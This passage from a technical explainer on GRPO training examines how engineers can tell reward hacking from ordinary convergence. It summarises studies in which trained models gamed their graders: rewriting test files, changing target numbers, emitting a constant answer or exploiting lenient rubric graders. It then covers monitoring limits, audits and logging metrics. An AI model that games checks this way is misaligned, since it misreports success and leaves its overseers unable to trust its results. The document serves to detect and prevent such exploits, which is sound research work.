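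Khalifa and colleagues infer "a form of mode collapse" by comparing sampling temperatures, though they don't plot entropy. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B exploited the test in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% at a temperature of 1. For Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to exploit the test through GRPO alone, the rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. They conclude that the 7B model has concentrated on a single strategy, while the 3B model gives more varied answers.

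The numbers don't clearly support this. A fully collapsed policy would behave the same at both temperatures, and the 7B model doesn't. The 3B model's steady 60% might even mean less variety on each prompt. If the model cheated 60% of the time on every prompt, always taking the most likely option should produce cheating nearly every time. A rate that barely changes suggests that cheating depends largely on the prompt, and that the model almost always cheats on some prompts and almost never on others. In that case, rewards would already be identical within many groups. Exploit rates for individual prompts would show whether this is happening.

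The exploit methods are better evidence of narrowing, because each model had converged on one. Virtually every exploit by the 7B model replaced the test, while every exploit by the 3B model changed the target number.

### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

In the simple model, each prompt has its own exploit rate. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns on one prompt can spread to the others. *Wrong the Same Way* isolates this effect with 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters. For each problem, the grader accepts the correct product and one wrong number. The experiment varies how many problems share the same wrong number, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the total number of grading errors fixed.

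Before reinforcement learning, the wrong number that the grader accepted made up about 13% of accepted answers. GRPO training with groups of eight lowered this share by about 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong number, but raised it by 66 points when all 64 problems shared one. The share switched from falling to rising when about a quarter of the problems shared the number.

This happens because training on a problem raises the number's probability if the problem accepts it as an answer and lowers it otherwise. With shared weights, these effects add up. To test this, each problem was given its own copy of the transformer, and how many problems shared the answer then made almost no difference.

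Whether training favours a wrong answer also depends on how often the policy already passes. To a first approximation, training favours a wrong answer if the share of its probability that falls on prompts where the grader accepts it exceeds the average pass rate. The full condition also weights prompts by how strongly their updates affect one another. As the pass rate rises during training, a wrong answer can spread at first and then decline. An exploit may therefore cause a temporary rise in reward variance without ever becoming dominant.

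This may explain why the constant answer of 0 was so successful under majority voting and why a rigged test function spreads so easily, since both work on every prompt. Deng and colleagues found related effects between coding problems. In the hard-coding runs, the prompts that most spread hacking to other prompts produced crude shortcuts, such as returning fixed outputs for particular inputs, although these were rarer than ordinary mistakes.

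The number of grading errors is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they are. In another experiment, the researchers started with both kinds of error and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Fixing the shared wrong number led to 98.7% true accuracy, while fixing the scattered ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The grader's reward stayed above 97% in every case, so the reward curve would not have revealed the problem.

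The setting is very small, and the researchers planted the wrong answers through supervised training before GRPO began. Results also varied with the learning rate and, when all problems shared the number, with the random seed. The direction of the effect is well supported within this setting, but the threshold of a quarter probably won't carry over to full-sized language models.

### Why exploitation grows gradually under rubric graders

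A rubric grader checks an answer against a list of criteria and gives partial credit for each criterion the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such graders to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel.

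Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the stronger grader, it showed no upward trend, staying at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. These are percentages of newly credited criteria, so they don't show how many answers contained an exploit.

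Exploitation didn't take off suddenly after a long wait, probably because the policy didn't have to discover anything rare. Before training, GPT-4o-mini already credited criteria that the panel's majority rejected, in 10% of medical judgments and 20% of science judgments. It often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for a point that the answer only implied. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training. Each mistake also adds only a small part of the reward, so exploitation can grow one criterion at a time inside answers that are otherwise reasonable.

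The model trained with the weak grader still got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A stronger grader helped but didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. In one comparison on medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader on 86% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78%.

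The main results don't include the share of tied groups, the reward variance or the entropy, but there is indirect evidence that many groups continued to have mixed rewards. In all four main runs, the training grader's reward peaked at or very near the last checkpoint. If every group had tied long before then, GRPO would have had no reward signal to keep raising it.

Ties are also much less likely with rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, the average rubric had about 26 criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prompt. Even if 25 criteria had become completely predictable and the last one still passed 95% of the time, only 44% of groups would tie. If two equally weighted criteria each passed half the time, there would be almost no ties.

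Rewards built from several criteria can prolong exploitation more than binary rewards would. GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so in an otherwise tied group it reinforces a single wrongly credited criterion at full strength, however small its weight.

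## Can training curves alone tell an exploit from ordinary convergence?

Training curves alone generally can't tell an exploit from ordinary convergence, because they can look the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong. They become useful evidence only when an engineer also knows something about the task or similar runs. The question is easiest to settle for reward variance.

Suppose the grader accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. A prompt's pass rate $p$ is then a sum:

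$$p = p_{\text{correct}} + p_{\text{exploit}}$$

With binary rewards, the expected variance within a group depends on this sum but not on how it divides, as three prompts with groups of eight illustrate:

| Correct answers | Exploiting answers | Pass rate | Expected variance | Unanimous groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 95% | 0.042 | 66% |
| 50% | 45% | 95% | 0.042 | 66% |
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 0.042 | 66% |

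The mean reward and the sizes of the advantages agree as well. A prompt that the policy always solves and one that it always exploits both have zero variance. (If the grader also rejects some correct answers, the sum needs another term, but the variance still depends only on the pass rate.)

This identity doesn't cover policy entropy, KL divergence or gradient norm, because they depend on the text of the answers as well as the rewards, but a more general argument does.

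### Why a complete training record isn't enough

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Christian Moya, Elliott Thornley and Guang Lin prove that even a perfect log of a training run can't guarantee that an engineer will detect an exploit. They make four assumptions:

- The grader gives every answer a reward of 0 or 1, by a rule that stays the same throughout training.
- The grader accepts every correct answer, though it may accept wrong ones too.
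- Training doesn't change which answers are correct.
- The log contains no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. Otherwise it can hold everything, including all the prompts, answers, rewards, weights and gradients, and anything computed from them.

The proof compares two cases that share the same prompts, starting weights, grader and training algorithm. In one case every answer the grader accepts is correct, and in the other some are wrong. If both runs also use the same random numbers, then at the first step the policy samples the same answers, the grader returns the same rewards and the algorithm makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from the same weights, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, so the two logs are identical for the whole run.

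A monitor that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it either raises a false alarm on ordinary convergence or misses the exploit. With different random numbers, the logs would differ but follow the same probability distribution, so the monitor's detection rate for the exploit would equal its false-alarm rate for ordinary convergence.

In an experiment from the same paper, a small language model had to rewrite a row of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. The trained model did very well if the developer wanted only those two digits, but it had learned to exploit the grader if the developer wanted the whole row. Entropy, reward and weights can't show which description is right, because they are the same in both cases.

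The same reasoning limits what an engineer can do after learning that exploits exist. For any monitor and any accepted answer, the accepted answers could be split into correct and wrong ones in a way that makes the monitor misjudge that answer at least half the time. An automatic adjustment that uses only the log can't be guaranteed to make exploits rarer without also making correct answers rarer, because the log would be the same if the correct answers were the exploits and the exploits were correct. This applies to a KL penalty, which uses only the policy and its reference model.

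### What makes the exploiting share grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin also work out when exploits gain ground on correct answers. They assume that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in very small steps, which removes sampling noise. Let $p_H$ and $p_G$ be the probabilities of exploiting and correct answers, averaged over prompts, let $p$ be their sum, and let $q = p_H/p$ be the share of accepted answers that exploit the grader. The log-odds of exploiting then change at the rate

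$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G-\bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert\bar{s}_H-\bar{s}_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar{s}_H$, $\bar{s}_G$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the average directions in weight space that make exploiting, correct and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The share of exploiting answers grows whenever the bracketed term is positive.

The second term in the bracket is never negative and increases with $q$, so the update favours exploits more when they already earn much of the reward. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. This could happen if, for example, learning to write a neat final line helped exploits more than honest solutions.

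For a single prompt, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of one reward. As it shrinks, the exploiting share stops changing, which agrees with the formula in *Wrong the Same Way*. But an engineer can't use the growth condition as an alarm, because calculating the bracket requires knowing which accepted answers are exploits.

A growing share of exploits doesn't always make correct answers rarer. Suppose the pass rate rises from 70% to 80%. If the exploiting share of accepted answers rises from 30% to 35%, correct answers rise from 49% to 52% of the total. If it rises from 30% to 45%, they fall from 49% to 44%, although the reward curve is the same. In general, correct answers become rarer when

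$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

The team ran three simulations of this with a simple policy that makes one choice per prompt, varying the share of accepted answers that were exploits at the start. Reward rose in all three. Correctness rose when the starting share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout at 50%.

### What a few correctness labels can do

The limits disappear if the engineer gets some outside information about correctness. Moya, Thornley and Lin use audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is truly correct. The obvious remedy is to push down the probability of every exploit that an audit finds. However, correct answers depend on the same weights and can fall too, as they did early in one of the simulations. The team therefore removes any part of the correction that lies along the reward gradient $g$:

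$$u = -\lambda\left(I-\frac{g\,g^{\top}}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right)\nabla p_{\text{audited}}$$

The correction $u$ is added to the ordinary update, $\lambda$ sets its strength, and $p_{\text{audited}}$ is the probability of the exploits found by audits. The correction has no immediate effect on how fast the pass rate rises. Since the pass rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an exploit, any probability the correction takes from exploits must go to correct answers. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the audits cover all the exploits the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the pull of the reward.

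In the digit-rewriting experiment, the policy was Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint fooled the grader. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% exploits and 40% answers that the grader would reject. After 20 rounds of training, averaged over five random seeds, the results on test prompts were:

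| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 2.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | All | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the correction | One quarter | 95.2% |

The drop from full to partial auditing is small, but the exploits in this task were all alike, so a correction based on a few copied hints probably points in roughly the right direction for the rest. A grader with many unrelated weaknesses would need more audits. The team also warns that mistaken labels weaken the correction and that very sparse audits make it noisy.

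### How far the impossibility result reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that works for every possible division of accepted answers into correct and wrong ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin point out that this doesn't imply every monitor fails on every task. Knowledge of the task can exclude some of those divisions.

The training log includes the text of the answers, which readers can judge using their own knowledge of the task. In the majority-vote run that collapsed onto the answer 0, anyone who knows some chemistry can see that the mass of sucrose in a solution isn't zero. Training curves leave out the text, so a reader can't make this judgment from the curves alone.

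A curve can still be informative to an engineer who knows the task. If a proof needs at least a few hundred tokens and the average answer has shrunk to 20, most of the accepted proofs must be wrong. The length curve is strong evidence here only because the engineer knows how long a correct proof has to be.

Successful forecasts of exploits also use information beyond the training curves. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to rank training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model by how soon exploits would take over. The rank correlation with the actual order was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. But the simulator learned from answers that a detector had labelled as correct, exploiting or other. With rewards alone, it could have distinguished only accepted answers from rejected ones.

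Experience with earlier runs is another kind of outside information. Under the theorem, runs with exploits may still tend to look different from ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that KL divergence spikes in 60% of runs with an exploit and 20% of runs without one, and that one run in ten has an exploit. A spike then raises the chance of an exploit from 10% to 25%, which is useful evidence but far from proof. This estimate holds only if the new run resembles the earlier ones. Most studies of proposed warning signs cover too few runs to estimate these rates.

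### Four diagnostics from *Predictable GRPO*

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose diagnostics meant to separate reward hacking from several other problems. They trained three models on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school maths problems, using group sizes of 4 and 16 and two random seeds for each. The models were Nemotron-Mini-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

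The diagnostic for reward hacking compares training reward with reward on held-out problems. In the team's model of training, the gap between the current reward and its final plateau shrinks exponentially:

$$R_\infty - R(t) = (R_\infty - R_0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ is the plateau and $\lambda$ is the rate of approach. The team estimates $\lambda$ separately for the training and held-out reward curves, then divides the held-out rate by the training rate. A ratio near 1 means that the two rewards approach their plateaus at similar rates, while a ratio near 0 is the proposed sign of hacking.

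| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out reward compared with training reward | Held-out reward lags | Nemotron and DeepSeek-7B lagged with groups of 4; Qwen kept pace with groups of 16 | Overfitting |
| Share of zero-advantage groups | The share climbs toward 1 | It grew during training, most visibly for DeepSeek-7B | The policy has learned the training problems |
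| Entropy read together with KL divergence | Entropy falls while KL rises | This happened in every run, most strongly for DeepSeek-7B and least for Qwen | Ordinary learning |
| Gradient norm and probability ratios | Either grows without limit | Both stayed bounded | Stale rollouts or too high a learning rate |

Only the held-out comparison is aimed at exploits, and these experiments don't establish that it works. The grader compared each final answer with the known solution, and Ghosh and colleagues don't identify any answers that exploited this check. Overfitting to the training problems would produce the same lag.

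Measurement error is another possible explanation. The team recorded held-out reward only every 100 steps, and its fitted curves matched the held-out data poorly for groups of 4. The diagnostic takes its plateaus from those fits, and both runs it flags used groups of 4. The ratio also becomes meaningless late in training, when the training reward has almost stopped rising, which is when an engineer would want to know why the rewards have become identical.

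A larger problem is that held-out reward doesn't lag behind training reward if the exploit also works on new prompts. In the digit-rewriting experiment, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, so the two rewards would have been nearly identical. Comparing them can catch exploits that depend on particular training prompts, but it misses exploits that work on any prompt, such as a rigged test function. Catching those requires a different grader as well as different prompts.

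The share of zero-advantage groups is even less informative about exploits. With groups of 4, a pass rate of 90% already makes 66% of groups unanimous. The share shows whether a flat reward curve coincides with a loss of training signal, but because of the acceptance identity, it can't show why the answers pass.

**Does the timing of the entropy drop help?** Ghosh and colleagues consider a fall in entropy fairly harmless if it comes after the reward has levelled off, and dangerous if it comes before. By "dangerous" they mean that average reward may no longer adequately describe how the policy is changing, which isn't the same as an exploit.

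As a test for exploits, the rule would raise many false alarms, because entropy normally falls while the reward is still rising, as it did in the runs by Cui and colleagues. The rule would also miss an exploit made up of varied text followed by one fixed line, since entropy might hardly change as the exploit spread. Even together, entropy and KL divergence can show that the policy has moved and become narrower, but not whether its new answers are right.

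### Sudden jumps in KL divergence and gradient norm

Evidence that KL divergence can reveal an exploit comes from image generation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo to score well on four reward models at once. Human experts judged that the generator began exploiting one of them, HPS, at step 200, when the images became oversaturated and showed striped distortions. The team then looked for signs of the exploit in 50 images per checkpoint, all made from the same prompt.

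| Training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HPS reward | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.245 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| KL divergence, HPS | 9.2 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 19.6 |
| KL divergence, CLIP | 5.5 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 18.1 |

Neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the rewards showed a clear break at step 200. KL divergence did jump, but it jumped for all four reward models at once, so it didn't show which one was at fault. By step 300, KL had fallen below its step 100 level for three of the four, including HPS, even though the team regarded the exploit as established by then. KL also varied widely between prompts. At step 300, CLIP's KL was 13.2 on one prompt and 4.9 on another, so changing prompts could hide a real jump or create a false one.

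These results carry over to GRPO only loosely, because the training method passed gradients directly from the reward models into the image generator. The study also reports a separate KL figure for each reward model, which suggests that it compares distributions of scores, whereas GRPO's penalty compares token probabilities. Oddly, the mean HPS reward fell after the supposed exploit began, even though the team defines reward hacking by rising scores. A single prompt may not represent the whole run.

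Ba and colleagues got better results from a vision-language model that looked at the images and had descriptions of each reward model's typical defects. The model agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 samples. The improvement came from judging the outputs, which a curve of reward statistics doesn't show.

A steady KL curve is weak evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the grader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, with little effect on the overall KL penalty. For example, suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and the trained policy always produces it but otherwise writes as before. The total divergence is $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which is only 0.014 nats per token over a 500-token answer.

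In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the gradient norm, or size of the gradient, increased when a policy began exploiting its grader. The researchers trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The grader was a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that saw the true answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The grader's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell.

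The proposed explanation is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in its score. The team tested this by adding a penalty on the gradient norm, with these results for true accuracy:

| Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
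| 1.5 billion parameters | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The large improvement suggests that the gradient norm is connected to this kind of exploit, but a rising norm can also be a false alarm. In Bay and Yearick's formula, the update from a prompt grows with the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the gradient can rise when any rare behaviour starts to spread, including a correct method that the policy has just discovered. Once every answer in a group passes, the reward gradient is zero whether the policy is using an exploit or a correct method. Ackermann and colleagues add that a grader might have broad, flat regions where it consistently accepts wrong answers. The gradient norm could then be misleading, and penalising it could even encourage the exploit, though they didn't see this in their experiments.

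**Fixed thresholds.** Some engineers set limits before a run and step in when a curve crosses one. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, suggests these starting points from runs on one or a few GPUs:

- **Entropy:** intervene if it stays below 0.10 for about 10 steps.
- **KL divergence:** treat about 0.5 as the maximum.
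- **Gradient norm:** clip it at 1.0, and treat spikes as a warning of instability.

According to Verma, such signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. They may help catch a run that is about to fail, but an exploit may never break the reward curve. The exploit with a total divergence of 6.9 nats would also stay far below the KL limit if the software reports KL per token.

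The entropy limit can also raise false alarms. In the experiments on repeated updates, entropy under standard GRPO with two or four updates per batch ended far below this limit, yet the model's accuracy more than doubled. Verma calls the limits starting points and advises engineers to measure their own.

The book also describes a kind of reward hacking in which reward stays flat or rises, KL rises, the text turns into nonsense or loops, and the score from a separate judge falls. The first two signs also fit ordinary learning, and the other two require someone or something to assess the answers. Verma therefore concludes that the reward can't be used to check itself.

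*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that a measure used to stop a run or penalise the policy comes under optimisation pressure itself. This applies to any of these curves when used to control training. For example, training a policy against a KL limit favours exploits that stay within the limit.

### Is dependence on the prompt a better signal?

Entropy measures how varied the answers to one prompt are, but it doesn't show whether those answers depend on the prompt. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that when agents act over several turns, their reasoning can stay varied on every prompt while becoming much the same across prompts. They call this template collapse.

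For a prompt $X$ and the reasoning $Z$ that the model writes, total entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

$H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning on a given prompt, which ordinary entropy curves approximate. $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt it came from. The two parts give four possible states:

| | Reasoning depends on the prompt | Reasoning ignores the prompt |
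|---|---|---|
| **Varied on each prompt** | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| **Uniform on each prompt** | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so the team uses a matching test. For a piece of reasoning from the current batch, the test calculates the probability the policy assigns to that text after each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on its prompt, the probability should usually be highest after the prompt that produced it. The measure is the share of texts matched to the right prompt. With 64 prompts, random guessing would give 1.6%.

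Wang and colleagues link template collapse to low reward variance. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew with variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. On prompts with little variance, the update therefore comes mostly from terms that don't depend on the task, which can make responses to different prompts more alike. This mechanism shouldn't affect a run that uses neither term.

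A version of the dependence measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with final task performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. It tracked performance more closely than entropy did, but the correlation was still modest. The study didn't test whether the measure detects exploits.

The measure can provide strong evidence of an exploit, but not strong evidence against one. Suppose a batch has 64 maths problems with 64 different answers, and the policy's complete outputs don't depend on the problem. On average, at most 1 in 64 outputs can be correct. If the grader accepts 90% of them, at least 88% of all outputs must be wrong but accepted. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the argument also uses task knowledge, namely that the problems have different answers. An engineer could use the same reasoning to detect a policy that answers every problem with only "Thought process:".

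High dependence on the prompt doesn't rule out an exploit. In the digit-rewriting task, each copied hint came from its own prompt, so matching answers to prompts would have been easy. A program that hard-codes the example outputs instead of solving the problem also depends closely on that problem. The matching test in *RAGEN-2* covers only the reasoning, so it can also miss an exploit that appears only in the action that follows. In the majority-vote run, the reasoning about sucrose was clearly tied to the question, and only the final answer had stopped depending on the question.

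## Which checks can settle the question, and what do hosted services show?

To explain a collapse in entropy or reward variance, an engineer has to find out whether the accepted answers are correct. The training record may not be enough to determine this, so most of the useful checks use outside information, such as judgments from a human reader or a second grader. The table lists six checks, roughly from least to most effort.

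| Check | What it can rule out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Split zero-advantage groups into all-high and all-low | Convergence and a working exploit, in the all-low groups | A grader that rejects correct answers also produces all-low groups |
| Read rollouts from the all-high groups | Convergence as the full explanation, if accepted answers are plainly wrong | A subtle exploit can look like a good answer |
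| Regrade accepted rollouts independently | A common exploit, if the verdicts agree | Both graders may have the same weakness |
| Compare held-out results under the second grader | Convergence, if accuracy hasn't risen | Overfitting can look the same |
| Measure pass@k under the second grader | Mode collapse that makes problems unsolvable | It misses lost methods if one working method remains |
| Close the suspected loophole and regrade | That loophole as the cause, if scores barely change | The policy may be using another loophole |

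### Sorting and reading the rollouts

In a hypothetical run with binary rewards and groups of eight, 700 of the 1,280 groups in the last ten steps are zero-advantage groups. The engineer looks up the reward shared within each of these groups and finds that 620 are all-high and 80 are all-low.

In the 80 all-low groups, the policy has neither learned to pass nor found a way to exploit the grader. The prompts may be too hard, the policy may have converged on one wrong answer, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. With graded rewards, a group can also tie on a middling score, so the engineer should check what the shared score is.

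The 620 all-high groups could reflect any of the three explanations. A single accepted answer that plainly fails the task proves the grader has a weakness, but not that the weakness caused the collapse. Warning signs include the same final answer to unrelated prompts, code that changes its own tests, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reasoning. If all eight answers use the same method, mode collapse is also possible. The engineer should also read some accepted answers from mixed groups, since an exploit that is still spreading will appear there first.

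Seeing the reference answer next to each rollout helps a reader tell whether the model failed or the reward model misjudged its answer. looput (2025), a contributor to the open-source training library verl, proposed adding reference answers to verl's saved rollouts because readers often couldn't tell which had happened from the model's answer and score alone.

### Regrading and testing on new prompts

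The second grader should work differently from the first. For code, it could run hidden tests that the policy's program can't reach. If the first grader is a language model, a second one with a similar prompt is a weaker choice because both may accept the same empty phrases. A grader that checks only final answers will accept lucky guesses, so OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide recommends rewriting tasks to make guessing harder, for example by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones.

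If the second grader rejects a correct answer, that answer can look like an exploit. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of correct answers and 90% of exploits. If it rejects 12% of the accepted rollouts, the estimated share of exploits is (12 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 8%. The engineer can measure both rates on a small set of answers that people have graded carefully.

Next, the engineer scores the current policy and an earlier checkpoint on new prompts with both graders. If reward on the training prompts has risen, the results usually suggest one of these explanations:

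| Held-out score, first grader | Held-out score, second grader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up by a similar amount | Ordinary convergence |
| Up | Flat or down | An exploit that also works on new prompts |
| Flat | Flat | Overfitting, or an exploit specific to the training prompts |

Regrading the training rollouts distinguishes the two possibilities in the last row, because an overfitted policy still answers the training prompts correctly. The size of the gap between the graders matters as well as its direction, because accuracy can rise while exploits spread.

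**The engineer should also use the second grader to measure pass@k.** The original grader counts exploits as successes, and a large $k$ increases their effect on the score. If the policy exploits the grader in 5% of its answers to a prompt and otherwise fails, pass@1 is 5% but pass@64 is $1-0.95^{64}$, or 96%. A policy that has only learned a rare exploit could therefore appear to solve more problems. To test whether the policy has lost the ability to solve some problems, the engineer should compare its pass@k with that of the starting model, using the same temperature and token limit.

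**Closing the loophole gives the most direct evidence of what an exploit contributed.** Suppose the policy has been replacing a test file, and 96% of its answers pass. The engineer locks the file and reruns the saved answers, and 40% pass. The drop measures how much of the reward depended on the loophole, but not whether the policy can solve the problems without it. To test that, the engineer samples new answers with the file locked. If 80% pass, the policy can usually solve the problems but was using the loophole anyway. If about 40% pass, the policy hasn't learned much of the task.

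A badly written correction to the grader can reject honest answers and so create a false positive. Fireworks AI, which sells hosted model training, advises customers to test a grader on known good and bad outputs. The same test works for a corrected grader.

### How many rollouts should an engineer audit?

To estimate how common exploits are, the engineer picks 60 of the 620 all-high groups at random and reads one random rollout from each. Suppose none is an exploit. If exploits make up a share $e$ of the accepted answers in these groups, the chance of this result is $(1-e)^{60}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

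$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049$$

With no exploits found in 60 rollouts, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is 4.9%. The approximation $3/n$ gives 5%. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 rollouts with no exploits. If one of the 60 had been an exploit, the bound would have been 7.7%, and the engineer would have had a specific loophole to close.

These bounds assume that the reader recognises every exploit. If the reader catches only 80% of them, the bound for a clean sample of 60 rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. The result also applies only to the steps and kinds of groups that the engineer sampled. An exploit can become common quickly, even from a low rate, so a clean audit at step 500 is weak evidence about step 700.

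Reading several rollouts from the same prompt provides less information, because a policy may exploit the grader every time on some prompts and never on others. Suppose the engineer reads five rollouts from each of 12 prompts. That is still 60 rollouts, but in the extreme case the other four from each prompt add nothing. The useful sample size is then 12, and the upper bound is 22%. More generally, with $m$ rollouts per prompt, the effective sample size is roughly

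$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how strongly exploits cluster by prompt, from 0 for no clustering to 1 for complete clustering. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 60 rollouts count as about 20 independent rollouts, and the bound is about 14%. The simplest fix is to take one rollout from each of 60 prompts.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare exploits, so the engineer should also read suspicious answers, such as the shortest or most repetitive ones. These answers shouldn't count toward the bound because they aren't a random sample.

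### What training libraries log

TRL, the Hugging Face library that contains the GRPO trainer, and verl are two open-source options. Their main metrics cover different things:

| Quantity | TRL | verl | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | `reward` | `critic/rewards/mean` | All rollouts in the batch |
| Spread of rewards | `reward_std` | Only `critic/rewards/max` and `min` | The whole batch, not each group |
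| Zero-advantage groups | `frac_reward_zero_std` | None | Share of rollouts in groups with identical rewards |
| Entropy | `entropy` | `actor/entropy` | Generated tokens |
| KL divergence | `kl` | `actor/kl_loss` | Generated tokens, only with the KL penalty on |

TRL leaves the KL penalty off by default, so many runs have no `kl` curve. The meaning of its `reward_std` metric has also changed between versions, so an engineer should check the versions before comparing curves from different runs. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the metric is by default the average of each group's standard deviation.

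The definition of `frac_reward_zero_std` also depends on a setting. With `scale_rewards="batch"`, the code in Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* tests the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. The metric is then 0 unless every reward in the batch is the same, even if the rewards within each group are identical.

Entropy averages can also differ. TRL averages over tokens, so long rollouts count for more. If a 1,000-token rollout averages 0.02 nats per token and a 100-token rollout averages 0.20, the average over all tokens is 0.036 nats, but the average of the two rollout means is 0.11.

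verl's metrics make zero-advantage groups harder to spot. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, which adapts verl's metrics function, records the mean, maximum and minimum of rewards and advantages, but no within-group spread. If the maximum and minimum advantages are both zero, every group in the batch is tied. Otherwise, the engineer has to calculate the share from individual rewards.

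verl-omni, an extension for training image generators, does report this. Its *Training Metrics* page defines `zero_std_ratio` as the share of groups without variance and `std_mean` as the average standard deviation within groups. It recommends watching `std_mean`, which typically falls before `zero_std_ratio` jumps. The same can happen with binary rewards. When the pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the average standard deviation in groups of eight falls from 0.46 to 0.34, while still only 17% of groups are unanimous.

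Saved rollouts are more useful than any of these averages. With `log_completions` on, TRL saves a table of prompts, answers, rewards and advantages, which is enough to tell groups whose rewards are all high from groups whose rewards are all low. The `log_unique_prompts` option limits the online dashboard's table to one answer per prompt, but the local file keeps every answer. An engineer can also add a second grader as a reward function with a weight of 0, so that TRL records its scores without using them in training.

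To measure pass@k, verl users need to change the default validation settings. According to verl's *Config Explanation* page, validation by default generates one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and logs none of the answers. A test with these settings can't measure how varied the answers are, and its exploit rate may differ from the rate at the training temperature.

### What hosted services show their customers

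Customers of a hosted training service see only what the provider makes available. The table summarises the documentation from four services. "Not listed" means the metric is missing from the documented list, but the service might still provide it elsewhere.

| Service | Entropy | Reward spread per prompt | Individual rollouts | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Available for open-weight models | Not listed | The customer's own grader can save them | In use in April 2026 |
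| Amazon SageMaker, for Nova models | Not listed | Not listed | The customer's own grader can save them | Beta in the documentation described below |
| Fireworks | Not listed | Can be calculated from rollout scores | Yes, with scores | Currently documented |
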